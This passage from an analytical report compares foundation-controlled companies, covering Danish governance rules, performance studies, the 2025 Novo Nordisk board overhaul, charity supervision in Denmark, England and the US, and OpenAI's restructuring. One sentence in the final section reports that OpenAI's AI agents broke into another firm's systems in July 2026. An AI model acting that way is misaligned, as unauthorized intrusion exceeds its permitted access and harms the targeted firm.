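The figure is less impressive than it looks, because each board decides which of its own members are independent. The Committee asks boards to judge whether members are really independent, not only whether they pass the formal tests, but nobody routinely checks their judgment. "Comply or explain" also comes from stock exchanges, where shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors. A foundation has no shareholders, so a weak explanation may have no consequences for its board unless the supervisor or a journalist takes an interest.

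The code does let the government try out rules before making them law. In December 2024 the Committee added a recommendation that foundations disclose their dealings with companies linked to directors and their families. *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), the bill Lidegaard introduced 18 months later, would add a similar duty to the accounting law. It would also require the whole board to decide on contracts with its own directors, in writing and on market terms.

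### How well foundation-controlled companies perform

Most studies compare the profitability of foundation-controlled companies with that of other companies, adjusting for size, industry and year. The usual measure is return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax divided by the value of everything the company owns. The table gives results from Thomsen's review.

| Companies studied | Compared with | Result for the foundation-controlled companies |
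|---|---|---|
| A sample from the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark, 1982–92 | Investor-owned and family-owned companies | No significant difference in returns; steadier earnings |
| 20 companies on the Copenhagen exchange, 1996–99 | 151 other listed companies | Similar returns to shareholders after allowing for risk, and similar profitability |
| Danish and Swedish companies, 2003–09 | Listed Nordic companies | Those on a stock exchange did better; those that were not did worse |
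| All those in Denmark, 2000–12 | Other Danish companies | Large ones had higher returns on assets; small ones had lower returns |
| Companies that moved into foundation ownership | Similar companies that did not | No significant change in performance |
| German companies | Others of the same size and industry | Similar return on assets; significantly lower return on equity |

The result for all Danish companies depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose nine small foundation-controlled companies with assets of 100 each earn 4%, one large one with assets of 9,100 earns 10%, and companies with other owners earn 7% whatever their size. The simple average for the ten foundation-controlled companies is 4.6%, but their combined profit is 946 on assets of 10,000, or nearly 9.5%. The real data follow the same pattern. The typical foundation-controlled company earns a lower return than companies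 with other owners, but foundation-controlled companies as a group earn a higher return on their combined assets.

When a sample is small, a finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that there is no difference. Suppose returns vary among companies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A one-year comparison of 20 companies with 151 then has a standard error of 10 × √(1/20 + 1/151), or about 2.4 points, so the averages would have to differ by about 4.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Several years of data help, but less than the number of observations suggests, because a company that does badly in one year often does badly in the next.

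Foundation-controlled companies also last longer and change their directors and executives less often. Some of that longevity comes from their legal form, because many charters prevent a foundation from selling. An ordinary company can be bought and disappear, which counts against its survival even if its owners got a good price. Slow turnover may reflect patience or a board that tolerates poor managers. One of Thomsen's own earlier studies found that the relative performance of foundation-controlled companies worsens as they get older.

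His review also reports that, contrary to what critics of self-perpetuating boards might expect, the companies of Danish foundations whose directors choose their own successors do no worse than those of foundations where an outside body appoints directors, and if anything do better financially. Outside appointment can go badly wrong, as in Italy, where local authorities directly or indirectly elect most of the directors of the foundations that own banks, and politicians dominate many boards. Those banks have had more bad loans and thinner capital than others. But Thomsen's comparison measures financial performance, and a foundation whose board has drifted from its charter can still own a profitable company.

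### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen looked for differences among foundations that might explain why some have better companies than others. They call the degree of separation between a foundation and its company managerial distance. It is greatest when the foundation has an independent board that shares no members with the company's. A stock market listing, outside shareholders and a charitable purpose also increase it, because they give the foundation reasons to see its interests as different from the company's.

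*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* combined such features into a single measure of distance and applied it to 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed significantly better. The paper argues that distance turns foundation directors into "virtual owners". Directors who do not help to run the company see it much as an investor would, through its results and its requests for approval, whereas directors who sit on both boards have already agreed to the plans they are supposed to judge.

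The explanation is plausible, and a separate study by Kuhn and Thomsen found that foundation-controlled companies with more independent boards tend to perform better. However, the measure combines things that may work in different ways. Analysts and outside shareholders watch listed companies, which also tend to be large, and in Denmark larger foundation-controlled companies tend to earn better returns. Causation could also run the other way, since a foundation with a thriving company can afford its own staff and attract directors who have no connection with the business.

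Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, so their result supports separate boards as a way to make a company more profitable. That leaves open whether separation also helps a foundation make a company give up profit for the sake of a mission, which is the question that matters most for AI developers. A separate board would probably find it easier to say no to the company, but it might not want to if it thinks like an investor.

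### Selection and money

Founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful. This makes foundations look better, as do foreign takeovers of other good Danish companies. The ideal test would use companies that changed owners for reasons unrelated to their prospects, but foundation ownership rarely changes. The study of companies that moved into foundation ownership comes closest, and it found no effect. That fits the view that good foundation-owned companies were mostly good to begin with.

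Thomsen notes that foundation ownership is most common in northern Europe, where trust is high and corruption low, and that good governance cannot be taken for granted elsewhere. Nearly all Danish industrial foundations have been under the same national law since 1985, so comparing them cannot show what that law contributes.

Thomsen wrote or co-wrote all but one of the Danish performance studies that he reviews, and his chapter ends by urging governments to allow more foundations of this kind. He does report weak results as well as strong ones. Industrial foundations also give heavily to Danish research and education, so Danish scholars who study them are studying possible funders. Neither point is a reason to reject the findings, but both make work from elsewhere more valuable. The German studies are a little less favorable. Share prices tended to rise on 22 announcements that a foundation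 was reducing its stake in a listed German company. But they did not fall significantly on 30 announcements of larger stakes, so investors did not seem to regard foundations as a serious handicap.

### When a Danish board fails

According to Thomsen, the supervisor rarely replaces a foundation board and intervenes more often over grants and directors' pay. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation that hoarded its surpluses until the supervisor ordered it to pay out, which is an example of a board failing its charter.

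The present Act lets a board keep reasonable reserves. If its grants are clearly out of proportion to its means, the supervisor can suggest that the directors reconsider. If the amount granted threatens to violate the charter, the supervisor must discuss it with the board and can then order the board to pay out more or less. These powers work well against hoarding, because anyone can compare the grants with the accounts. A board that spent the same surplus on a foolish acquisition could do the charity more harm, but the supervisor could object only if the deal endangered the charter or the foundation's survival.

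It is hard to know how many boards fail in less visible ways. Foundations must send the supervisor a list of everyone who receives their money, but they can keep the list out of public view by filing it as a separate document. The small number of dismissals may mean that directors behave well, or that the supervisor settles most problems in private. In November 2025 the accounting firm PwC warned foundations in *Fonde Live 2025* (2025) that the supervisor was paying special attention to conflicts of interest and directors' independence, the two subjects on which the code mostly relies on boards to judge themselves.

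## What happened when the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced its company's board?

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the board of Novo Nordisk disagreed over how many of the company's directors to replace, and how soon. Seven directors left, and within 24 days the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was also chair of the company. The foundation wanted to revive the company's growth, a proper aim under its charter, but it set aside its own principle that the two boards should have different chairs. Sørensen won re-election as company chair in March 2026.

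### What the foundation owns and what it can decide

The foundation wholly owns Novo Holdings, which has 28.05% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Novo Holdings' A shares alone carry 76.02% of the votes. Novo Nordisk cannot vote the shares it has bought back, so the foundation's effective share of the votes is slightly higher than 77.28%. It was about 77.4% when the dispute became public, based on the share counts in Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025).

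The other shareholders own 72% of the company but have less than 23% of the votes. Electing a director takes only a simple majority, so they cannot elect or keep anyone the foundation opposes. They have more influence over the company's articles, because changing those takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's 2025 annual report. With 28.05% of the capital, the foundation could pass a change alone only if no more than about 42% of the capital were represented (28.05% divided by two-thirds).

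### How the two boards fell out

Novo Nordisk launched its weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. Then it could not make enough of the drug, American pharmacies sold copies they mixed themselves, and its rival Eli Lilly took much of the market. The shares lost 56% in the 12 months to October 21, 2025 (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). Sales still rose 10% in 2025 at constant exchange rates (Novo Holdings, *Annual Results 2025*), but investors had expected far more.

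The foundation first stepped in that May. Sørensen opened talks with the company's chair, Helge Lund, and asked for more seats on the company board and a faster replacement of the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* gives the fall in the share price as one of the reasons. Jørgensen agreed to go, and Sørensen joined the company board as an observer. Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, and Jørgensen had been one of his executives. Sørensen later told investors, on a call that BioSpace covered, that the two boards had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen.

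Maziar Mike Doustdar, who had run the company's international operations, took over in August. In September he announced that the company would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs to save 8 billion kroner (about $1.2 billion) a year. The foundation supported Doustdar and his plan, so by October the two boards agreed on who should run the company and what he should do, but they still disagreed about the company's board. Lund's side proposed adding a few people with particular skills and otherwise keeping continuity. The foundation wanted a much wider change and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March.

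Sørensen argued that the old directors had been too slow to see how the American market was changing, and so too slow to make managers act. He also blamed them and the managers for hiring so many people that the company then had to dismiss 9,000. "This is a huge failure," he said, in remarks that Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* also reported.

This criticism reflects on the foundation too. Shareholder-elected directors serve one-year terms, so the foundation's votes had put all of them in office at that year's annual meeting. If the company board missed the warning signs, so did people close to the foundation. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, had been a company director for years, and the foundation kept him on. Henrik Poulsen, the company's vice chair, also sat on the board of Novo Holdings, which Sørensen chaired.

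Nobody finished a formal review of the old board's work. The directors answered their yearly evaluation questionnaire shortly before they left, but the company drew no conclusions from it because it did not consider it relevant to do so once most of them were leaving. At the November meeting, the outgoing board defended its record by pointing to the rise in the company's market value, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026).

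### Why the directors did not fight

Lund announced on October 21 that the boards could not agree. He explained that his board had considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and decided to call an extraordinary shareholder meeting for November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund, Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election there.

Sørensen told investors that this "was not of our wish", since the directors had chosen to step down. That is formally true, but they had little to gain by staying. Their terms would have ended in March, and Danish company law lets a shareholder with 5% of the capital demand an extraordinary meeting sooner. A contested vote would have led to the same result after weeks of public argument, while the company was already laying off thousands of people.

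The foundation could not replace the four directors elected by the company's employees, and Kutay also stayed. Five of the nine people on the new board had therefore served on the old one. This gave the board some continuity, although the four employee-elected directors had no part in choosing the shareholders' candidates.

At the meeting, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, formerly Pfizer's head of research, had withdrawn the night before because of personal circumstances unrelated to the company or the foundation, according to Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025). His withdrawal left the board with five shareholder-elected directors, only two of whom, de Jong and Engels, counted as independent.

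The table shows the main links between the three levels at the end of 2025.

| Person | Foundation | Novo Holdings | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lars Rebien Sørensen | Chair | None; chair until November 2025 | Chair |
| Lars Green | Director | Chair | None |
| Steen Riisgaard | Director | Director | None |
| Britt Meelby Jensen | None | Vice chair | Director |
| Kasim Kutay | None | Chief executive | Director |
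| Cees de Jong | None | None | Vice chair |

De Jong also chairs Novonesis, the successor to the enzyme maker Novozymes and another company the foundation controls. He meets the formal definition of independence, but the foundation's votes put him in both posts. Engels, a former finance chief of Danske Bank, was the only newly elected director without another post in the group.

### One chair for two boards

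Nine years earlier, *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk* (Thomsen, 2016) had described how carefully the group separated the boards of the foundation, Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk. Nobody could sit on more than two of the three. The foundation and Novo Holdings took only a few seats on Novo Nordisk's board, which could approve budgets and projects without asking them. Two foundation directors sat on Novo Holdings' board and two Novo Holdings directors sat on Novo Nordisk's, but the only person on both the foundation's board and Novo Nordisk's was an employee representative. Thomsen thought this managerial distance had probably helped the company succeed.

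Sørensen left Novo Holdings to keep to the limit of two boards. He then chaired both the foundation and Novo Nordisk, while Novo Holdings, the level between them, had a new chair, Green, who also answered to him on the foundation board. If Green thought that Novo Nordisk was doing badly, he would have to say so to Sørensen, its chair.

No Danish rule prevented Sørensen from chairing both the foundation and the company. The law stops a foundation's chair from being an executive of the company without the supervisor's consent, but Sørensen is not an executive. The code of practice recommends that most foundation directors stay off the company board, and one shared chair does not breach that. The foundation's own principle was stricter, as its FAQ acknowledges. The foundation wants each company to have an independent chair, to keep an "arm's length relationship and balance of power". The foundation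 board called Sørensen's appointment a temporary exception, because the company needed a chair with deep experience of its business and the drug industry.

That is a good reason for Sørensen to chair the company, but it does not explain why he also had to remain chair of the foundation. He handed the chair of Novo Holdings to a colleague that November, and could have done the same at the foundation for two or three years. The foundation would then have had a chair who could judge his work at the company from outside.

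The foundation has some safeguards. Its board elects its chair every spring by a simple majority, any member can propose someone else, and Sørensen leaves the room when the others discuss his positions. But one of his two stated tasks at the company is to find his own successor. He also chairs the committees that nominate directors at the foundation and at the company, so anyone who wanted him to leave sooner would have to start by persuading people he had helped choose.

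### What the other shareholders said

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the company's third-largest shareholder, abstained on all the candidates without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes. Neither fund could affect the result. The Norwegian fund's B shares were worth $5.54 billion in June and made up 1.79% of the company, but they carried only about 0.6% of the votes.

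Some investors objected mainly to the scale of the change. Lars Hytting, a trader at an investment firm that held the shares, called it "a clean sweep" and could not recall one as large at a company of that size. Others worried about one man holding both posts. On the October call, an analyst described the foundation's intervention as a bit of a coup, and Sørensen said he would rather not hear that word. When a reporter asked whether the foundation's power might scare away other shareholders, Sørensen said he hoped not and that the foundation did not want this kind of governance in the future. At the November meeting, he promised to look after the interests of all shareholders and to hear the minority's views.

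The reaction was mixed. Markus Manns, a fund manager at Union Investment, which also held shares, thought Sørensen well qualified, according to RTÉ's *Novo Nordisk chair and independent directors to exit in strategy dispute*. The shares fell only about 2% on the day of the announcement. Outside shareholders wanted growth to recover as much as the foundation did, so most of their complaints were about how the foundation had used its power.

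Sørensen had described a dispute about speed and scope, but Lund suggested that more was at stake. He told the November meeting that the two sides had failed to agree on "governance principles" as well as on who should sit on the board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025). His wording could mean that the company board was also resisting closer supervision by its owner, in which case the vote decided that question too.

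### The board in 2026

At the annual meeting on March 26, 2026, shareholders addressed one of the complaints by adding three independent directors, Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, which made five of the eight shareholder-elected directors independent. The foundation had planned some of these additions before investors protested, so they were not simply a concession. Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that the meeting also re-elected Sørensen as chair and made Poul Weihrauch an observer, with a view to electing him as a director in 2027. The announcement did not name a successor for the chair.

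Under his original plan, Sørensen would leave the company post between November 2027 and November 2028, but no rule requires him to. The foundation will decide each March whether to re-elect him, and it could extend the exception for as long as its own board agreed.

Executives continued to leave. By November 2026 Karsten Munk Knudsen, the finance chief, was preparing to go after 27 years at the company. He was the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce their departure since spring 2025, according to *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026). The workforce had fallen to about 68,800 by March, nearly 10,000 fewer than when Sørensen became chair. These figures show how much the company has changed but not whether it is better run, and a year is too short for a new board to have much effect on which drugs reach patients.

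### Mission or commercial recovery?

The foundation's charter makes these hard to separate, since its first purpose is to give the group's companies a stable basis for their business and research. A falling share price does not by itself threaten that basis, but losing the American market to Eli Lilly might. Much of the money for the foundation's other purposes also comes from the companies. Novo Holdings received 15.4 billion kroner (about $2.3 billion) from them in 2025, and Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* attributes the increase in the foundation's grants to Novo Holdings' results.

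Still, the foundation publicly cited market share, growth, the share price and the pace of change, as any large investor would. Neither side accused the other of neglecting diabetes patients or medical research. According to BioSpace, the restructuring that the foundation backed eliminated entire research divisions, which is awkward for an owner whose charter protects the company's research. The foundation could reply that a company in decline would eventually have to cut more. Its motive was probably commercial recovery, which the charter allowed. The foundation did not have to give up any profit for its mission, so the dispute is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose between the two.

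The Novo Nordisk case is better evidence of how quickly a controlling foundation can act. The foundation replaced the board less than a month after deciding to do so, though it took much longer to decide, since the shares had been falling from the middle of 2024. OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to act in 2023, but their dismissal of Altman was reversed after five days because the staff wanted to keep him and could leave for Microsoft. The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept the new chief executive and his plan, and unhappy shareholders could only sell their shares.

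The foundation could have made a bad decision just as quickly, because the old company board could not block it and the supervisor could not have overruled a business judgment. If Sørensen turns out to be the wrong chair, the other nine members of the foundation board are best placed to remove him.

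## Who can force a board to change in Denmark, England and the United States?

If the directors of the Novo Nordisk Foundation broke its charter and refused to leave, the Danish Business Authority could remove them by its own order. In England, the Charity Commission has a similar power over the trustees of a charity. In the United States, a state attorney general usually has to persuade a judge to remove directors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, can tax American directors who overpay themselves but cannot dismiss them. American law relies more on prevention, through a tax that makes it ruinously expensive for most private foundations to control a company.

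### Three systems compared

The English column of the table describes the Charities Act 2011, which also applies in Wales. The American column gives the usual position, because the rules differ from state to state.

| | Denmark | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Foundations that run or control a business, unless the business is trivial or another public body supervises them | Charities, though some, such as many universities, have a different main regulator | State attorneys general: charitable assets. IRS: tax-exempt organizations |
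| Regular reports | Accounts, a list of grant recipients, and a response to the code of practice | An annual return, plus accounts and a trustees' report from larger charities | A yearly tax return, open to the public; many states also require registration |
| Change of purpose | The Authority must agree, and so must a second agency unless parliament drops that rule | The Commission must agree | A court must agree for a charitable trust; a nonprofit corporation can often amend its own charter, but must usually spend earlier gifts on the old purpose |
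| Removal of directors | The Authority | The Commission, after opening an inquiry, or a court | A court, usually at the attorney general's request |
| Others who may sue | The board, for the foundation's losses; donors, according to Eldar and Ørberg | The attorney general; people with an interest in the charity, if the Commission or a judge permits it | Directors, in many states; outsiders rarely |

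In Denmark, the Act on Commercial Foundations covers foundations that do business, and Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark* names it as the main law that applies to that foundation. In England, supervision depends on whether a foundation's purpose is charitable. The Scott Trust exists to preserve a newspaper, so it has no equivalent supervisor.

The Act published by Retsinformation gives the Danish supervisor several powers short of removal. It can call a board meeting, appoint a second auditor, or send in investigators at the foundation's expense. It can fine directors daily or weekly until they meet their legal duties. It can also decide to sue them for losses they caused the foundation, so directors who hold a majority cannot protect themselves by voting not to sue. Directors can challenge most of its decisions before an administrative appeals board within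 four weeks, or go to court. The appeals board cannot hear complaints about demands for information or the start of an investigation, which makes it harder for a foundation's board to stall.

The English Commission can open an inquiry, take evidence, search for records and order a charity to take a particular step. Eldar and Ørberg find that the Danish Authority's powers are largely similar. In the United States, the powers are split between the attorney general, who can investigate and go to court, and the IRS, which can tax improper payments or withdraw an organization's tax exemption. Withdrawing the exemption mostly hurts the people the charity is meant to help, because the money comes from the charity, not its directors.

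### A board that will not leave

Suppose a foundation with five directors controls a company. Its charter limits each director to ten years. Three of them have served for 13 years, and each is paid $500,000 a year for work that similar foundations get for $100,000, so the foundation overpays by $1.2 million a year. The other two directors ask them to leave, but the three refuse and outvote them.

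**In Denmark**, the two dissenters could complain to the Business Authority, and the auditor would have to report a significant breach of the charter. The Authority can remove a director who does not meet the charter's requirements, and it can appoint a replacement if the board does not fill the seat as the charter prescribes. *Erhvervsdrivende fonde*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO, confirms that the Authority can remove single members or a whole board. But if the ten-year limit were only the foundation's custom, long service would not be a ground for removal.

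The Authority can also cut board fees. Steffensen explains in *Nyeste lovgivning på fondsområdet*, a presentation for the accounting firm PwC, that the Authority does not approve board pay in advance. But in October 2025 it published guidance on what a board should consider, including the time its members spend, the size of the foundation, their other paid posts in the group and the fees at comparable organizations. The guidance also covers less obvious kinds of pay, such as a business trip with a spouse or an exclusive dinner, which probably count as unlawful payouts. The power to cut fees covers directors' pay but not executives' pay, so someone who holds both jobs must keep the two amounts apart.

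The three directors might have trouble explaining how they reached $500,000. In *Afgørelse Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond arbejdende bestyrelsesformand og inhabilitet* (2024), a case about a foundation's working chair, the board had not minuted its discussion of the fees. It had started from the previous years' amounts and adjusted them for extra work and rising prices. The decision stresses that directors with a conflict of interest must stay out of the discussion as well as the vote.

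The Act sets no deadline for the Authority. The Authority must normally hear the directors before it decides, but an expired term is easy to prove, so it could remove them within weeks if it gave the case priority. Deciding on the right fee would take longer.

*Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the bill that the Danish government introduced in June 2026, would require directors to resign if they no longer met the charter's requirements. The Authority could remove them if they disagreed that they had to go. Auditors would also have to report a significant breach even if the board had already corrected it. Steffensen writes that many people have read the present Act as excusing them from this. Under the new rule, the three directors could not avoid a report by repaying the excess shortly before the audit.

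**In England**, the fees would probably be unlawful even if $500,000 were the going rate. Charity trustees normally serve unpaid, and a charity can pay them only if its governing document, the law, the Charity Commission or a court allows it. The Commission could open an inquiry and, if it found misconduct or a need to protect the charity's money, suspend the three trustees, initially for up to a year. It could also freeze bank accounts and appoint an interim manager to run the charity. It normally has to give trustees at least a month's notice and consider their reply before removing them against their will. Removal disqualifies a person from serving as a trustee of other charities.

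Suspension is the fastest tool in any of the three countries, because it can take effect before anyone has settled the facts. But a full inquiry often takes more than a year, and the trustees can appeal to a tribunal.

**In the United States**, the three might break no rule by staying. Many state laws let a nonprofit's directors remain in office until someone elects their successors, so a majority that never holds an election can stay for years. The two dissenters would need a charter that clearly ended the term at ten years. They could then sue in many states, or ask the attorney general to sue. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but a fight over removal can last for years. Many such fights end in a settlement, as Pennsylvania's disputes with the Hershey trustees did.

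The IRS could tax the excess fees. If the foundation were a public charity, each of the three directors would owe 25% of the excess $400,000, or $100,000, for each year, and would have to return the excess with interest. A director who did not return it in time would owe another 200%, or $800,000. At a private foundation the initial tax would be 10%, but the 200% tax would be the same. The IRS would have to notice the overpayment first, though, and the foundation would typically file the tax return reporting the fees months after the year ended. The directors could also keep their seats while they disputed the tax.

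### How much supervision there is

In 2025 the Danish Authority had 1,447 commercial foundations on its register and opened 32 cases on the basis of a risk assessment, or about one for every 45 foundations, according to Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), its report on its own inspections. It also opened 539 cases on the roughly 344,000 annual reports that businesses filed, or about one for every 640 reports.

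The figure suggests fairly close supervision, but a case can end without any finding against the board. The Authority's key figures count cases but not the staff who handle them, and foundations are only one of its five areas of supervision, alongside company registration, accounts, auditors and money laundering. If it picked 32 foundations at random each year, each would be picked once every 45 years on average. Choosing by risk is a better use of the time, provided that the risk shows up in documents the Authority receives. The accounts will show if directors pay themselves too much, but the documents may not show that directors have stopped questioning the company's managers.

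England's Charity Commission has a much bigger job. It has roughly 500 employees and about 170,000 charities on its register, or one employee for every 340 charities. It opens roughly 100 formal inquiries a year, about one for every 1,700 charities. It also handles thousands of less formal cases, so the inquiry rate understates its work and cannot fairly be compared with the Danish rate. Eldar and Ørberg credit the Commission with closely monitoring how charity-controlled businesses serve their missions, but it seems unlikely that it could do that for more than a few of them.

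American supervision is even more limited. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found about 355 full-time posts in the state offices that regulate charities, or roughly one for every 3,000 of the country's more than a million charities. Almost a third of the offices had less than one full-time post each. The IRS examines well under 1% of the returns that tax-exempt organizations file, and it mainly checks whether their activities fit their tax exemption. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that the agency has the practical capacity to judge whether a subsidiary is serving its parent's mission.

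Individual cases vary widely around these averages. An attorney general can move lawyers from other work when a dispute gets heavy press coverage, so a famous charity may receive more attention than any Danish foundation, while an obscure one may receive almost none.

None of the supervisors is equipped to judge how well a foundation runs its company. Eldar and Ørberg argue that none of the three systems properly regulates outside investors' influence on a foundation's subsidiary. The English Commission could remove a trustee who took a bribe from an investor. It would find it much harder to act against an honest board that gave in to an investor's threat to withdraw its money, because the board could reasonably say it was protecting the charity's main asset.

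### Supervisors who must win elections

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 American states. An elected attorney general does not owe the job to the governor and cannot easily lose it for upsetting a powerful charity. Local people can also take complaints to someone who needs their votes, as they did at Hershey, which helps when they have no legal right to sue.

The same incentive can distort which cases attorneys general pursue, as the Hershey disputes suggest. An attorney general wins more votes by stopping the sale of a well-known employer than by asking why a board's fees rose by 10% a year. The problem is extreme for a charity that says it exists to benefit all of humanity, because its attorney general answers to the voters of a single state.

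An American attorney general usually needs a judge to remove a director or block a transaction, so a weak case brought for publicity should fail. But many boards settle before a judge rules, because a long public fight with the state is expensive even for a board that expects to win. A politician could do more harm with an agency that can remove directors without going to court.

Denmark and England do not elect their supervisors, but politics still has some influence on them. The Danish Authority is part of the business ministry. In England, ministers may not direct the Commission's work, but they appoint its chair. In 2018 the government appointed Tina Stowell, a former Conservative minister, although a committee of members of parliament had unanimously rejected her. An appointed supervisor has less reason than an elected one to seek publicity, but the public has fewer ways to punish it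 for neglect.

The best arrangement would probably have professional staff choose routine cases by risk and a court decide whether to remove board members. American states could move toward this without giving up elections, mainly by hiring more people for their charity offices.

### The American tax on controlling a company

The United States has dealt with foundation-controlled companies differently since 1969. In American tax law, a *private foundation* is a charity funded by one donor or a few. Congress worried that rich families would put their companies into such foundations, keep control, and use the tax benefits to enrich themselves. A 1965 Treasury report described such abuses. Eldar and Ørberg criticize its evidence as anecdotal and point out that strong rules against self-dealing did not yet exist.

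The US tax on *excess business holdings* generally applies when a private foundation, its major donors, their families and its managers together hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. If the founder's children keep 15% of the votes, the foundation may hold only 5%.

Suppose a founder leaves a foundation an entire company worth $100 million. The foundation normally has five years to reduce its stake to 20%. If it still owns the whole company after that, its excess holding is worth $80 million, and it owes a tax of 10% of that, or $8 million, for each year it stays above the limit. If it still does not sell after the IRS acts, it owes a further 200%, or $160 million, which is more than the company is worth. The tax is meant to make foundations sell, and a well-advised foundation would do so before owing that much.

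A founder therefore cannot copy the Novo Nordisk Foundation by setting up an ordinary American private foundation, which would have to give up control of the company within a few years of receiving it. Private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which is awkward when their wealth is in a company that tends to reinvest its profits.

The tax is probably the main reason foundation-controlled companies are rare in the United States, but not the only one. England has no such tax and lets a charity own most or all of a trading company, yet it has few large examples. The best-known was the drug company Wellcome, which the Wellcome Trust controlled until Glaxo bought it in 1995. English trustees have a duty not to put a charity's assets at undue risk, which discourages them from keeping nearly everything in one business. American trustees have similar duties, so some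 foundations would have sold their companies even without the tax.

### The exception of 2018

The food company Newman's Own, which the actor Paul Newman had left to his foundation, faced a deadline to sell in 2018. In February of that year Congress passed an exception that let the foundation keep it. A private foundation may now own a whole company if it meets several conditions:

- It holds all the voting stock and did not buy it, so the shares must come as a gift or a bequest.
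- The company pays out its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the year.
- The founder's family and other major donors do not run the company, and they and the company's managers do not make up most of the foundation's board.

Eldar and Ørberg consider the exception too rigid, because a company that must pay out its income cannot grow as Novo Nordisk did, by investing in new drugs. They overstate this a little, since the law allows the company to keep a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs. But they are right that the company cannot sell voting shares to outside investors, which is the larger problem. The exception suits a salad-dressing maker that can pay for its own growth, but not a business that needs billions from investors.

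Another exception covers investments that a foundation makes mainly for its charitable purpose and not for income. In theory, it could let a foundation control a company with a social mission. The foundation would have to monitor how the company used the money and report on it to the IRS. Eldar and Ørberg know of no private foundation that has gained control of a company this way.

### Why a public charity escapes

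The tax applies only to private foundations. Congress reasoned that charities with many donors, and institutions such as hospitals and schools, were less likely to be used for one family's benefit. Hershey's trust exists to run a school, which helps explain how it could keep its chocolate company.

A charity without such a function can qualify by showing that it gets enough support from the public, usually at least a third of its total support over five years. In the most common version of the test, gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total, although gifts from government bodies and most other public charities count in full. Suppose a charity receives $100 million over five years, $60 million of it from one person. If the other $40 million comes from 20 people who give $2 million each, all of their gifts count, along with $2 million from the largest donor.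 Public support is then 42%, and the charity passes. If the $40 million comes from four people who give $10 million each, only $2 million counts from each of the five donors. Public support is then 10%, and the charity fails the one-third test.

The two charities in this example have the same money and the same largest donor, and the test does not measure whether the directors do their job. The 20 smaller donors may never look at the accounts and usually have no right to sue. The test roughly indicates whether one family could be using a charity for itself, but it is a poor guide to whether the charity will keep to its mission once it controls a valuable company.

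Some founders avoid the tax in other ways. Patagonia's split between votes and profits avoids it because the trust is not a charity and the nonprofit is a social-welfare organization, so neither is a private foundation. The founder's family gave up the money without selling the company, and no rule requires the company to pay the nonprofit anything.

OpenAI's nonprofit was classified as a public charity, so unlike a private foundation, it could control a company that had outside investors and could issue any number of new shares. The IRS had little reason to examine how the nonprofit used that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were therefore the officials best able to challenge its board. In 2025 they set conditions for its restructuring.

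## What did two attorneys general require of OpenAI, and what has changed?

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, provided that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The foundation elects the company's directors, and a committee of its board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI has since appointed a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, as the attorneys general required, but the foundation's other nine directors also sit on the company's board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did before the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026. California sued the foundation and the company over that attack in November.

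### How the plan changed

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. That December, OpenAI proposed that a new company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a critique from a campaign against the plan.

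OpenAI dropped that version in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings then spent months reviewing the revised plan, with the investment bank Moelis advising her on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price.

The nonprofit gave up direct management of the business, which until 2025 had put its mission before profit in every decision. It also gave up its claim to any profit above the caps OpenAI had set on investors' returns. In exchange for the removal of the caps, it received ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares later. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot work out whether this was a good trade.

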